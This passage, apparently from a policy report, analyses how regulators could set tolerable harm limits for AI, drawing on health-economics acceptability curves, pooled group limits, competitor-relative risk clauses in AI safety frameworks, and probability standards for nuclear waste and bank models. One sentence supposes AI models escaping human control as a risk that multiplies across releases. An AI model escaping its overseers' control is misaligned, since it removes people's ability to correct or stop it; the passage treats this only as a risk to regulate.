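The second theorem adds a condition, called tradeoff consistency, that restores ordinary expected utility. It requires comparisons of changes in outcome to hold in every circumstance. If going from 0 to 100 deaths is exactly as bad as going from 100 to 250 when use is heavy, it must also be exactly as bad when use is light. Castagnoli and LiCalzi proved that preferences satisfy this condition if and only if a single utility function fits every circumstance, and that both are equivalent to the target being independent of the payoffs. They also extended both theorems to infinitely many circumstances under suitable continuity assumptions.

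A regulator whose limit varies with circumstances is therefore still consistent in Savage's sense, as long as its preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle. But it now needs a separate disutility curve for each circumstance, rather than a single curve, to judge whether the gambles it permits are reasonable. It also needs evidence about how harm and the limit vary together, which will probably be scarcer than evidence about either alone.

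The theorems also assume that the limit is the same for every option. Castagnoli and Li Calzi considered the more general case, in which each option may have its own target, and called it "unmanageable" for practical purposes without further assumptions. It helps to assume that similar options have very similar targets, because small changes to an option then have nearly the same effect as they would under ordinary expected utility. Health economists have argued for years about a probability whose target can change completely from one option to the next.

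### The dispute over cost-effectiveness acceptability curves

Health services often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. To compare treatments, analysts choose a threshold, which is the most the service will pay for one QALY. They then calculate each treatment's net benefit by multiplying its QALYs by the threshold and subtracting its cost.

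Because costs and effects are uncertain, a computer draws possible values for them many times and calculates the net benefits for each draw. The cost-effectiveness acceptability curve shows how often a treatment has the highest net benefit at each threshold the service might use. According to *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), an article from OHE, a British health economics research body, Ben van Hout and colleagues introduced the curve in 1994 because the usual confidence intervals work badly for a ratio of two uncertain quantities. Official guidance in Britain and expert recommendations in the United States later included it. Policymakers find the curve easy to read because it gives one probability for any price they are willing to pay.

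The curve causes little trouble when one of two treatments is clearly better. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, 2006) applied it to a trial of 4,060 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Drugs that controlled the heart's rate cost $5,077 less per patient than drugs that controlled its rhythm, and patients lived slightly longer on them, though this difference was not statistically significant. At a threshold of $50,000 per year of life, rate control was cost-effective in 99.94% of 10,000 resamples of the data. Even so, Fenwick and colleagues warned that, in general, the curve should not be used to decide which treatment to adopt.

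*Generating, Presenting, and Interpreting Cost-Effectiveness Results in the Context of Uncertainty* (Bilcke and Beutels, 2022) uses a small example with three treatments to show what can go wrong. The figures are net benefits in euros, relative to the existing treatment, in four equally likely draws.

| | Existing treatment | New treatment 1 | New treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0 | −38,400 | −38,500 |
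| Draw 2 | 0 | 1,950 | 1,900 |
| Draw 3 | 0 | 2,300 | 36,200 |
| Draw 4 | 0 | 28,200 | 1,700 |
| Average | 0 | −1,488 | 325 |
| Chance of being best | 25% | 50% | 25% |

New treatment 1 is the most likely to be best, but on average it is worse than changing nothing. It comes first in two draws, one of them by only €50, and falls far behind in the others. New treatment 2 has the highest average, although it comes first in only one draw.

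The two rules also disagree in real evaluations. Bilcke and Beutels examined a study of typhoid vaccination in Nepal that compared four policies across 2,000 draws. At a threshold of $250 for each year of healthy life saved, routine vaccination with a catch-up campaign for children up to age five had the highest expected net benefit. It was the best policy in only 7.25% of draws, while not vaccinating was best in 70.6%. But in the draws where not vaccinating wasn't best, it lost more than $58 million on average compared with the best policy. Vaccination with the catch-up campaign lost an average of only $15.8 million in the draws where it wasn't best.

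Barton, Briggs and Fenwick showed in *Optimal Cost-Effectiveness Decisions* that the option with the highest expected net benefit may never be the most likely to be cost-effective, whatever the threshold. This can happen when the options' results are correlated and some vary more than others. In *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, Epstein (2019) compared seven treatments for varicose veins and found one that was not the best on average at any threshold but was the most likely to be best above £65,000 per QALY. At £20,000, it ranked first in a third of the draws and fifth or worse in more than a quarter. A treatment with very variable results has more chances to rank first, and the acceptability curve does not penalise it for ranking last.

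### How the chance of being best differs from the probability of acceptability

The curve measures the probability that an option is the best of those compared, whereas P(*H* ≤ *T*) is the probability that its harm stays within a limit. The chance of being best therefore depends on which other options the analyst includes. In the example with three treatments, new treatment 2 has a 25% chance of being best. Leaving out new treatment 1 raises that chance to 75%, because new treatment 2 beats the existing treatment in three of the four draws. Its chance of meeting a fixed target would be the same in both comparisons.

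The probability that an option turns out best is also a probability of meeting a target, where the target is the highest net benefit among the other options. This target differs for each option and may be strongly correlated with the option's own result, so the theorem that links independent targets to expected utility does not apply. A regulator could set a target like this by defining the tolerable limit as the harm that a competitor's model causes.

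If all three treatments instead have the same independent target, uniform between the lowest and highest net benefits in the table, new treatment 2 again ranks first with a score of 0.520, followed by the existing treatment at 0.515 and new treatment 1 at 0.495. This ranking matches the order of their average net benefits, as the theorem implies.

The health economists' criticism therefore does not refute the acceptability rule, but part of it still applies, because both probabilities measure how often an option succeeds and not by how much it fails. With a known target of €1,800, new treatment 1 meets the target in three draws and new treatment 2 in two, so the rule selects the treatment with the worst average.

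A health service funds many treatments, so gains on some can make up for losses on others, whereas nothing would make up for an AI catastrophe. This difference gives a cautious regulator a reason to put more weight on the worst outcomes than expected harm does. The acceptability rule puts less weight on them once the harm exceeds the highest plausible limit, so the difference does not support the rule.

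### What health economists recommend

Barton and colleagues would use the curve to describe uncertainty but not to choose an option. They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected net benefit and using a graph called the cost-effectiveness acceptability frontier to show the probability that this option is the best. Epstein suggests reporting the probability that each option ranks second, third and so on, which would show when a treatment often ranks either first or last. This could be useful when a health service wants to approve several treatments, though Epstein warns against combining the ranks into a single score.

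Bilcke and Beutels prefer to report expected net loss. In each draw, an option's loss is the gap between its net benefit and that of the best option. Averaging these gaps gives €16,588 for the existing treatment, €18,075 for new treatment 1 and €16,263 for new treatment 2. The option with the lowest expected loss always has the highest expected net benefit, because each option's expected loss is the average of the best results minus that option's expected net benefit. *"Time Traveling Is Just Too Dangerous" but Some Methods Are Worth Revisiting* also argues that expected loss curves overcome the limitations of acceptability curves.

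The lowest expected loss also equals the most it would be worth paying for research that removed all the uncertainty before the decision. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. In Nepal, it was $14.6 million at a threshold of $250 per year of healthy life, where one policy had a 70.6% chance of being best. At around $700, no policy had even a 50% chance, so the decision looked more uncertain. Yet at $750, perfect information was worth less than $10 million, because a wrong choice would have lost less.

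A regulator comparing two sets of safeguards for an AI model could similarly calculate how many more people, on average, would die under the chosen safeguards than under whichever set is better in each scenario. A large number would justify more testing before release. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) also argues that policymakers need expected outcomes, uncertainty and potential losses to judge whether risks are acceptable. The probability that harm stays within an acceptable limit gives only part of that information.

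### A vaccine rule with both kinds of test

A regulator can use both an average and a probability. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises the UK government on vaccines, and the recommendations annexed to its *Code of Practice* (2013) require a vaccination programme to pass two tests. The most plausible estimate of the programme's extra cost per extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) must be no more than £20,000, and there must be no more than a 10% chance that the true figure exceeds £30,000.

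The second test requires a 90% probability of staying within a known limit. The working group that proposed it was concerned that a mistake would be hard to reverse, and that a poor vaccine might use up money and room in the vaccination schedule that better treatments needed. It stressed that the 10% allowed chance of exceeding the limit was "not technical advice", only a reasonable figure given its members' different values. Bilcke and Beutels cite the committee's guidelines as an example of choosing the option most likely to be cost-effective, but the procedure in the 2013 code doesn't rank programmes by that probability, and a programme with a high probability can still fail on the central estimate.

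A similar pair of tests would rule out option E. If a regulator capped expected harm at 100 deaths and also required a 95% chance of staying within a known limit of 200, options A and B would pass and E would fail, despite its score of 99%. But the regulator would have to calculate expected harm as an average. The working group generally based its most plausible estimate on the most likely value of each input, and the most likely outcome for option E is no deaths. If the first test used that estimate instead, E would pass both tests.

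It is unclear whether the 10% test still applies. *Review of Cost-Effectiveness Methodology for Immunisation Programmes & Procurements* (2016), by CEMIPP, a group the Department of Health had set up, proposed reducing the two figures to £15,000 and £25,000. The UK government's response, *Cost-effectiveness methodology for Immunisation Programmes and Procurements (CEMIPP)* (2019), rejected the £15,000 threshold, which had been the reason for lowering the other figure. JCVI's web page, *Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation*, now announces an update to the code and gives only the £20,000 test in the meantime.

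A probability test can also change how much evidence firms want to collect. Uncertainty counts against a new vaccine, so the working group behind the two tests expected its proposals to encourage manufacturers to produce more evidence. CEMIPP noticed that the incentive could reverse when the government was deciding whether to end an existing programme. If officials had to be 90% sure that ending it would not do too much harm, poor evidence would help to keep the programme going. CEMIPP recommended using only the central estimate as a formal test in these cases and considering the uncertainty informally.

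The same problem would arise with an AI system already in use. If the regulator must be 90% sure that withdrawing it is right, the developer benefits from keeping the evidence weak. If the developer must show a 90% chance that the system's harm stays within the limit, weak evidence counts against the developer, but the regulator may have to withdraw a system that is probably safe.

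## Where the distribution of the tolerable limit comes from

To score a system with the acceptability rule, the regulator needs a probability distribution for the tolerable limit, *T*. Testing the system gives evidence about the harm, *H*, but not about how much harm people should tolerate. For that, the regulator has to consult people, who may agree on a limit in principle without knowing what figure it implies, or may want different limits.

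### Shared limits and individual limits

Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate the difference with a university department. Suppose all its members want it to be excellent, which they agree means ranking in the top five nationally. They may still disagree about how many publications and good teaching evaluations this requires. Each member can give a probability that a given level of performance would be enough, and the department must then pool these probabilities.

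If each member instead wants to advance their own reputation, there is no common target to estimate. The department then faces a problem of social choice, in which it must combine its members' conflicting aims into one decision. Bordley and LiCalzi point to a large literature on the impossibility of a reasonable general-purpose method for doing this.

An AI regulator's distribution for the tolerable limit, *T*, could reflect either ignorance or conflict. Suppose a legislature has decided that AI should be no more dangerous to the public than medicines are. Officials may disagree about how many deaths a year that allows, but better data on medicines would bring their estimates closer together. If patients' groups, trade unions and software firms want different amounts of protection, better data would only show more precisely how much they disagree. The distribution of *T* might look identical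 in both cases.

### Three formulas and three answers

Suppose a regulator asks three groups whether 100 deaths a year from some class of AI systems is within the tolerable limit. They answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. (Like the earlier AI figures, these are invented.)

If the groups share a limit, the regulator can average their answers, which is one well-known way of pooling opinions:

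(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73.

If they have separate limits, the regulator needs a principle of fairness. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that an outcome might count as acceptable only if it is acceptable to everyone. When the limits are independent, the probability of that is the product of the answers:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

They also suggest that it might be enough to satisfy at least one member. The probability of that is 1 minus the chance that the harm exceeds every group's limit:

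1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.99.

A regulator could also choose an intermediate rule, such as requiring that the harm be acceptable to at least two of the three groups, which gives a probability of 0.85. Averaging makes sense for separate limits too, because 0.73 is then the expected share of groups for which 100 deaths is within the limit.

With a pass mark of 95%, an option certain to cause 100 deaths passes only if one satisfied group is enough. With a pass mark of 80%, it also passes if two groups must be satisfied. The groups' answers are the same in each case and give no reason to prefer one formula over another. Choosing the formula is a political decision, even if a statistician makes it, because it determines whether a worried minority can block a product that most people would accept.

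The product also depends on the limits being independent, an assumption that Bordley and LiCalzi call "mildly restrictive". It seems more restrictive than that for AI, because one well-publicised accident could make every group less tolerant at once. The table compares independent limits with limits that rise and fall together as closely as possible given the three answers.

| What the regulator requires | Independent limits | Limits that move together |
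|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups' answers | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Within everyone's limit | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Within at least two groups' limits | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Within at least one group's limit | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the limits instead tend to move in opposite directions, the probability of satisfying everyone can fall as low as 0.20. Only the average stays the same whatever the connection between the groups. (The regulator must still allow for any link between the limits and the harm itself.)

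The product formula also requires the regulator to decide what counts as a group. If the most worried group splits into two organisations with the same opinion, and the regulator treats them as independent, the score falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Ten groups that are each 90% sure a harm is tolerable produce a score of only 0.35.

Bordley and LiCalzi assume that everyone answers honestly, but lobbyists would have reason not to. A group could veto any harm under the product formula by answering 0, and a group close to the industry could get any harm accepted under the at-least-one formula by answering 1. If the score is instead the average of three groups' answers, one false answer can move it by at most 1/3.

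The formula affects how the regulator treats catastrophes. Suppose there are two groups, and each considers every limit between 0 and 1,000 deaths equally likely. Either group on its own would minimise expected deaths, and so would a regulator who averaged their probabilities. If the regulator requires a harm of *h* deaths to be within both limits, the probability that the harm is acceptable is (1 − *h*/1,000)². This is the "probably low" distribution from the earlier comparison, under which a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths was better than 50 certain deaths. If the harm only has to be within one of the limits, the probability is 1 − (*h*/1,000)², which is the "probably high" distribution, under which 50 certain deaths were better.

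Giving both groups a veto therefore produces a regulator who is stricter about small harms and more willing to risk a disaster, which neither group wanted. Bordley and LiCalzi proved a related result about targets, that a group trying to meet every member's target is risk-seeking if all its members are.

### Where a regulator could look for a limit

The simplest source is a figure that a legislature writes into law. *T* is then a known number, and the regulator has nothing to pool. The figure has democratic authority, but a known limit doesn't account for how far the harm falls below or above it.

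Legislators would still need a basis for the figure. A company might use its risk-bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as the risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This measure protects the company, but harm to the public could far exceed the amount that would threaten a large developer.

Legislators could also look at risks that the public already tolerates. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reported a survey of 933 Australians, of whom 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. It gives the risk of death in aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. It also reports that experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*,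 compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

The 4,000-fold gap compares what people want with what experts expect. The experts' figure is evidence about *H*, so only the public's answer bears on *T*, and that answer is consistent with very different limits. If AI must cause no more deaths than aviation does, the limit is about 150 a year. If it must be as safe per use as aviation is per flight, the limit depends on how much people use it. At a billion uses a day, a risk of 1 in 30 million per use allows about 33 deaths a day, or 12,000 a year, which is 80 times the first limit.

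Existing safety limits often restrict the probability of harm rather than the amount. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The stricter figure corresponds to a *T* of zero deaths and a pass mark, α, of 99.9999%. It doesn't indicate whether 10 deaths would be much worse than one.

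Experts disagree about which source to use. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts. On average, respondents moderately supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other safety-critical industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving.

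But the experts agreed more strongly (0.82) that limits from other industries might not apply to AI. They also wanted different risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). A regulator who followed that advice would need a separate distribution of *T* for each type.

Researchers can survey the public about a particular use of AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) gave people a scenario in which generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts. On five-point scales, they rated the risks an average of 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude. They then explained the trade-offs behind their willingness to accept those risks. Asking about trade-offs improves on the aviation question, which leaves out what people would get in return. But a regulator can't convert a severity rating of 3.02 into deaths or dollars.

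None of these results provides a distribution for *T*. To get one, researchers could describe a class of AI systems and its benefits to survey respondents, then ask each person for the largest number of deaths a year they would accept. The share of people who name at least 100 would be the averaged probability that 100 deaths a year are tolerable. Many people would probably answer zero, since saying so has no consequences for them. If 30% did, any option certain to cause even one death a year would score at most 70%.

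Discussion might produce more considered answers. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who put the lowest acceptable profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%, then debate why one would settle for 8% while another insists on at least 10%. A citizens' panel could discuss a limit on deaths caused by AI in the same way, though it is more likely to converge if its members share a limit than if they want different things.

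In the work by Schuett and colleagues, experts' support for public input into thresholds was only 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This worry applies much more to *H* than to *T*. People need expertise to estimate how many deaths a model might cause, but they can decide how many are too many without it if someone explains the benefits and the alternatives.

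### Limits that depend on other models

A regulator could avoid asking anyone how much harm is tolerable by comparing each new system with what already exists. If existing technology causes *B* deaths a year and a new system may add at most *m*, the limit on the total is

*T* = *B* + *m*.

A limit on marginal risk therefore sets *T* indirectly. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally sensible and easier to measure than total risk. But *T* changes whenever *B* does.

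European transport has a principle called GAMAB, French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The tolerable limit therefore gets stricter as the state of the art gets safer, which can improve safety.

AI companies have used baselines that can loosen the tolerable limit. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective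 than the other developer. OpenAI (2026) still calls this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar clause in its policy in 2025, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would be small. It has since rewritten the policy, and Williams and Freund call the rewrite the most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The version in force since July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

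A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already use an unprotected model, strict safeguards on another model cost money and may protect hardly anyone. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. The argument also fails for accidents, such as bad medical advice, because more people are exposed when a second company lowers its safeguards. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both could nearly double the risk.

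Even if every company measures its marginal risk perfectly, the total risk can keep growing. If existing models cause 100 deaths a year and each new one is allowed to add 10, the total could reach 200 after ten releases, even though every model passed. Under a fixed limit of 150, the sixth would have failed. If each model is instead allowed to raise the total by 10%, ten releases could take it to 259 and twenty to 673. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It raises particular concern about models whose weights anyone can download, because developers cannot effectively withdraw them.

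Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the permitted increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. After twenty releases, the permitted total would then be 300 deaths instead of 673, but it would still keep rising.

The limit can also jump if it depends on rivals' systems. Suppose a regulator sets *T* at the harm caused by the most dangerous rival model, and a firm's own system is certain to cause 200 deaths. The firm's system scores 0 if the rival causes 50 deaths and 1 if the rival causes 500, so the least careful company sets the standard for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues add that if firms may count the systems they expect their rivals to build, each could behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's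 clause for making its risk tolerance depend on other companies', and argues that OpenAI should set the tolerance in advance and choose safeguards to match.

Fixing the baseline at a past date would help. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that the second baseline can make each model look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. But even with a 2023 baseline, twenty models that each add 10 deaths would together add 200. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively. A regulator would therefore have to set *T* for all the models together and divide it among them.

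### Whether a distribution hides the choice

Suppose the regulator announces a 73% chance that 100 deaths a year is tolerable. Unlike a weather forecast, this probability may never be checkable. A critic could object that the regulator has passed off a value judgement about who may be harmed, and for whose benefit, as a technical estimate. It would be more honest to announce a limit of 100 deaths and defend it.

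The objection is harder to answer when people want different limits. If officials share a limit but are unsure where it lies, the 73% at least describes their uncertainty. If one group would accept 100 deaths and another never would, both may be certain of their limits, and the 73% is a compromise between them expressed as a probability.

A defender of the rule can reply that the alternatives also contain value judgements. A regulator who minimises expected deaths has decided that every death counts equally, and a company that promises to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk has decided what is sufficient without saying so. A published distribution gives opponents something specific to criticise, because they can calculate which gambles it permits. Caputo and colleagues make a similar case for stating what level of risk is unacceptable, which they say "sharpens the debate" and forces people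 to decide how much risk they will accept.

This reply is convincing only if the regulator publishes each group's answers, the formula used to pool them and the reasons for choosing those groups, as well as the pooled figure. An average of 0.73 could come from three groups that all answered about 0.73, or from two that answered 1 and one that answered 0.2. In the second case, one group thinks the harm is probably intolerable, but readers couldn't tell that from the average alone.

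Publication doesn't give anyone the right to set the limit, either. Caputo and colleagues say that who sets risk levels is a political question, and that governments have so far left it to the AI companies. Of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the experts disagreed most with the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They disagreed less strongly that governments alone should set them (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Their concern that conflicts of interest could influence the process had the second-highest agreement in the survey (1.54).

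A panel would still need a formula for combining its members' answers, and the result would depend on who the members were. If the panel chose its own members and formula, companies would have a reason to lobby over who sat on it. An elected legislature has a better claim to make these choices, and should make them before anyone knows which systems would pass. The panel could then supply the probabilities.

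## Probability limits in nuclear waste, banking and aviation rules

Once a legislature or panel has chosen a tolerable limit, the regulator has to tell firms what they must prove. Regulators of nuclear waste, banks and aircraft publish a standard and test each applicant against it. Ranking options by their probability of acceptability doesn't set such a standard, because one option always comes first even if all of them are dangerous.

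### The three numbers

A complete standard contains a harm limit *T*, which is now a known number, a pass mark α and a confidence level γ. The applicant passes if the evidence gives confidence of at least γ that

P(*H* ≤ *T*) ≥ α.

The pass mark and the confidence level are both percentages, but they measure different things. Suppose a town wants to be 95% confident that its new wall has at least a 99% chance of keeping the streets dry in any year. The 99% reflects how the river's height varies from year to year, while the 95% reflects the fact that the engineers have only a few decades of records and may have misjudged how often the river rises above the wall. A higher wall would reduce the chance of a flood, while longer records would only make the engineers surer of their estimate.

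In classical statistics, 95% confidence describes how the test performs. A wall that falls short of the pass mark has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of passing walls that are good enough can still be lower than 95%. If 100 bad walls and 10 good ones are tested, five bad ones may pass along with the ten good ones, so only 10 of the 15 that pass would be good enough.

A confidence level can also make one system fail while a riskier one passes. Suppose experts are 90% sure that an AI system, F, has a 1% chance of causing unacceptable harm in a year, and 10% sure that a hidden flaw raises that chance to 20%. Its average chance is (90% × 1%) + (10% × 20%) = 2.9%. System G is thoroughly understood and has a 4% chance. If α is 95%, both systems pass on their averages. If γ is also 95%, F fails because the experts are only 90% sure that it meets the pass mark, while G passes despite being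 more likely to cause unacceptable harm.

Someone who maximises expected utility would prefer F, since only the average matters to them. The theorem that links the acceptability rule to expected utility therefore doesn't justify the confidence level. The justification is practical, since the firm controls most of the evidence and a confidence level makes missing evidence count against the firm, as the working group behind Britain's vaccine tests intended.

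### A salt mine and the next 10,000 years

At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, the US Energy Department buries clothing, tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium from defence work. The waste lies 655 metres underground, in chambers cut into an ancient layer of salt that will slowly close around it. The department must show the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that the plant still meets the disposal standard.

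The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006) limits how much radioactive material may escape from a waste plant over 10,000 years. The chance of releasing more than a set quantity must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than ten times that quantity must be less than 1 in 1,000. The set quantity depends on how much waste the plant will hold, and the EPA counts it as one unit. The Code's *Results of performance assessments* (2006) adds a confidence level of at least 95%. The standard therefore sets α at 90% for a limit of 1 unit and 99.9% for a limit of 10 units, with γ at 95% for both.

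The department uses simulations to assess whether the plant will comply over 10,000 years. EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 34* (2006) describes the simulations for the 2004 application. The final model had 56 uncertain inputs, each with its own probability distribution. A computer drew one value for each input, then simulated 10,000 possible futures with those values fixed. The department counted the futures in which the release exceeded each size to produce a curve showing the probability of exceeding that size. It repeated this with new draws until it had 300 curves.

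The method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Each curve assumes one set of site properties, and only events vary along it, such as whether someone drills into the waste. The assumed properties differ from curve to curve because scientists don't know them exactly.

The department then averaged the 300 curves. The average curve gave a 1 in 10 chance of a release above 0.088 units, where the limit is 1, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release above 0.60 units, where the limit is 10. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.091 and 0.68, so the plant met both limits by a wide margin.

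This 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because the test concerns only the average of all the curves that the chosen distributions could produce. It allows for the error from sampling only 300 curves. Running more curves would narrow the interval without adding any knowledge about salt or plutonium. The individual curves varied much more than the interval suggests. At a probability of 1 in 10, a tenth of them gave releases above 0.148 units.

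The rule partly makes up for this by requiring the department to publish the full range of curves, so readers can see the bad cases even though only the average has to comply. The range must include enough curves to give a 95% chance that the highest one lies above 99% of all possible curves. With 300 independent curves, that chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95.1%.

The confidence interval also doesn't protect against wrong inputs. The EPA found several mistakes in the 2004 application, including a calculation that the department had run 50 times instead of 100, and ordered a new assessment. It found larger problems in the next decade's work. According to the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the department had raised the assumed share of boreholes that drillers would seal along their whole length from 4% to 40%, which considerably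 reduced the estimated releases. The EPA thought full sealing was much less likely at this site because drillers could probably get a waiver. It also found errors in a chemistry database that had led to underestimates of the concentrations of some dissolved radioactive elements by a factor of about ten.

The EPA dealt with these disputes by running the department's own computer programs with different inputs. The agency did so again when the department wanted to add two new disposal areas (EPA, 2025).

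| Probability of a larger release | Limit, in units | Energy Department's estimate | EPA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.54 | 1.97 |

The EPA's inputs made the estimates about four times as large. In the 2004 assessment, the confidence interval extended only 3% above the average at the lower limit and 13% at the higher one. The plant passed in 2025 because its estimates were so far below the limits that they stayed below them even when four times as large. An applicant just inside a limit could meet the same 95% test and still fail once someone corrected its inputs.

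### What a second limit adds

If the standard had only the 1 in 10 limit, the plant could run a 9% risk of a release of any size. The 1 in 1,000 limit rules this out for releases above 10 units.

We can measure the difference by calculating the highest average release that each version of the standard would allow. Let *M* be the largest release that is physically possible. With only the 1 in 10 limit, the worst plant that could pass would release 1 unit with a probability of 90% and *M* units otherwise, so its average would be

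0.9 + 0.1*M*.

With both limits, the worst plant would release 1 unit with a probability of 90%, 10 units with a probability of 9.9% and *M* units with a probability of 0.1%. The average would then be

0.9 + 0.99 + 0.001*M* = 1.89 + 0.001*M*.

If *M* is 1,000 units, the second limit lowers the highest possible average from about 101 units to 2.9. If only the average mattered, a release ten times as large would be allowed a tenth of the probability, but the standard is stricter and allows it only a hundredth.

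Both formulas still depend on *M*. The plant cannot release more than it contains, so *M* is finite and a regulator can calculate it from the plant's inventory. An AI regulator could copy the two limits but would have no inventory from which to calculate *M*.

The limits also apply only to events that the standard covers. In February 2014 an accident contaminated part of the plant, and the department stopped burying waste there for nearly three years. Neither limit applied to the accident, because the containment rule covers releases after disposal. The plant also needs a state hazardous waste permit, which New Mexico was moving to revoke in December 2026, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026).

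### Counting a bank's bad days

Bank supervisors can check predictions against outcomes because banks gain or lose money every trading day. A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for national bank regulators, sets the 99%, and the bank estimates the loss with its model. Under the waste-plant rule, by contrast, the regulator sets the quantity and the applicant estimates the probability.

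Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank backtests its value-at-risk by comparing it with the bank's results over 250 trading days, about a year. Each day on which the loss was larger than the value-at-risk counts as an exception. The bank counts exceptions once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had held its positions unchanged since the previous evening, and the higher count applies. A day with missing figures also counts as an exception.

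If the model is correct and the days are independent, each day has a 1% chance of an exception. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is then

C(250, *k*) × 0.01*ᵏ* × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻*ᵏ*,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The average is 2.5 exceptions. The Committee sorts the results into a green zone (0–4 exceptions), an amber zone (5–9) and a red zone (10 or more). Adding up the probabilities shows that a correct model lands in the green zone 89.2% of the time, in the amber zone 10.8% of the time and in the red zone 0.025% of the time, or once in about 4,000 years.

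The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also gives these probabilities for inaccurate models, such as one that should cover 99% of days but covers only 98%, so that exceptions are twice as common as they should be.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
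| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single cut-off because any choice would either reject too many correct models or accept too many inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of correct models and still accept 12.8% of those that cover only 97% of days. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

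Supervisors respond in steps instead. To set a bank's capital requirement, they multiply its risk figure by 1.50 if its model is in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and 2.00 in the red zone, where they may also forbid the model. A bank with five exceptions can explain what went wrong before the supervisor acts.

The test treats a model as correct until the exceptions become hard to explain. The amber zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model would produce that many or fewer at least 95% of the time, and the red zone begins at the equivalent number for 99.99%. The confidence level therefore protects the bank from having a correct model judged faulty, whereas at the waste plant it protects the public from the plant being wrongly approved.

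The result would be very different if the burden of proof were reversed and a bank had to show with 95% confidence that its model covered at least 99% of days. A year without an exception would not be enough, because a model that covers exactly 99% of days has an 8.1% chance of such a year. The bank would need 299 days in a row without an exception. A standard that requires 95% confidence therefore also needs to specify who has to prove what.

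The Committee is more lenient with individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year. By the Committee's figures, a desk whose losses exceed its value-at-risk on 4% of days, four times as often as they should, would still have 12 or fewer in 79.5% of years. (Desks must also have no more than 30 exceptions at the 97.5% level.)

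### Why banks now measure the average loss in the tail

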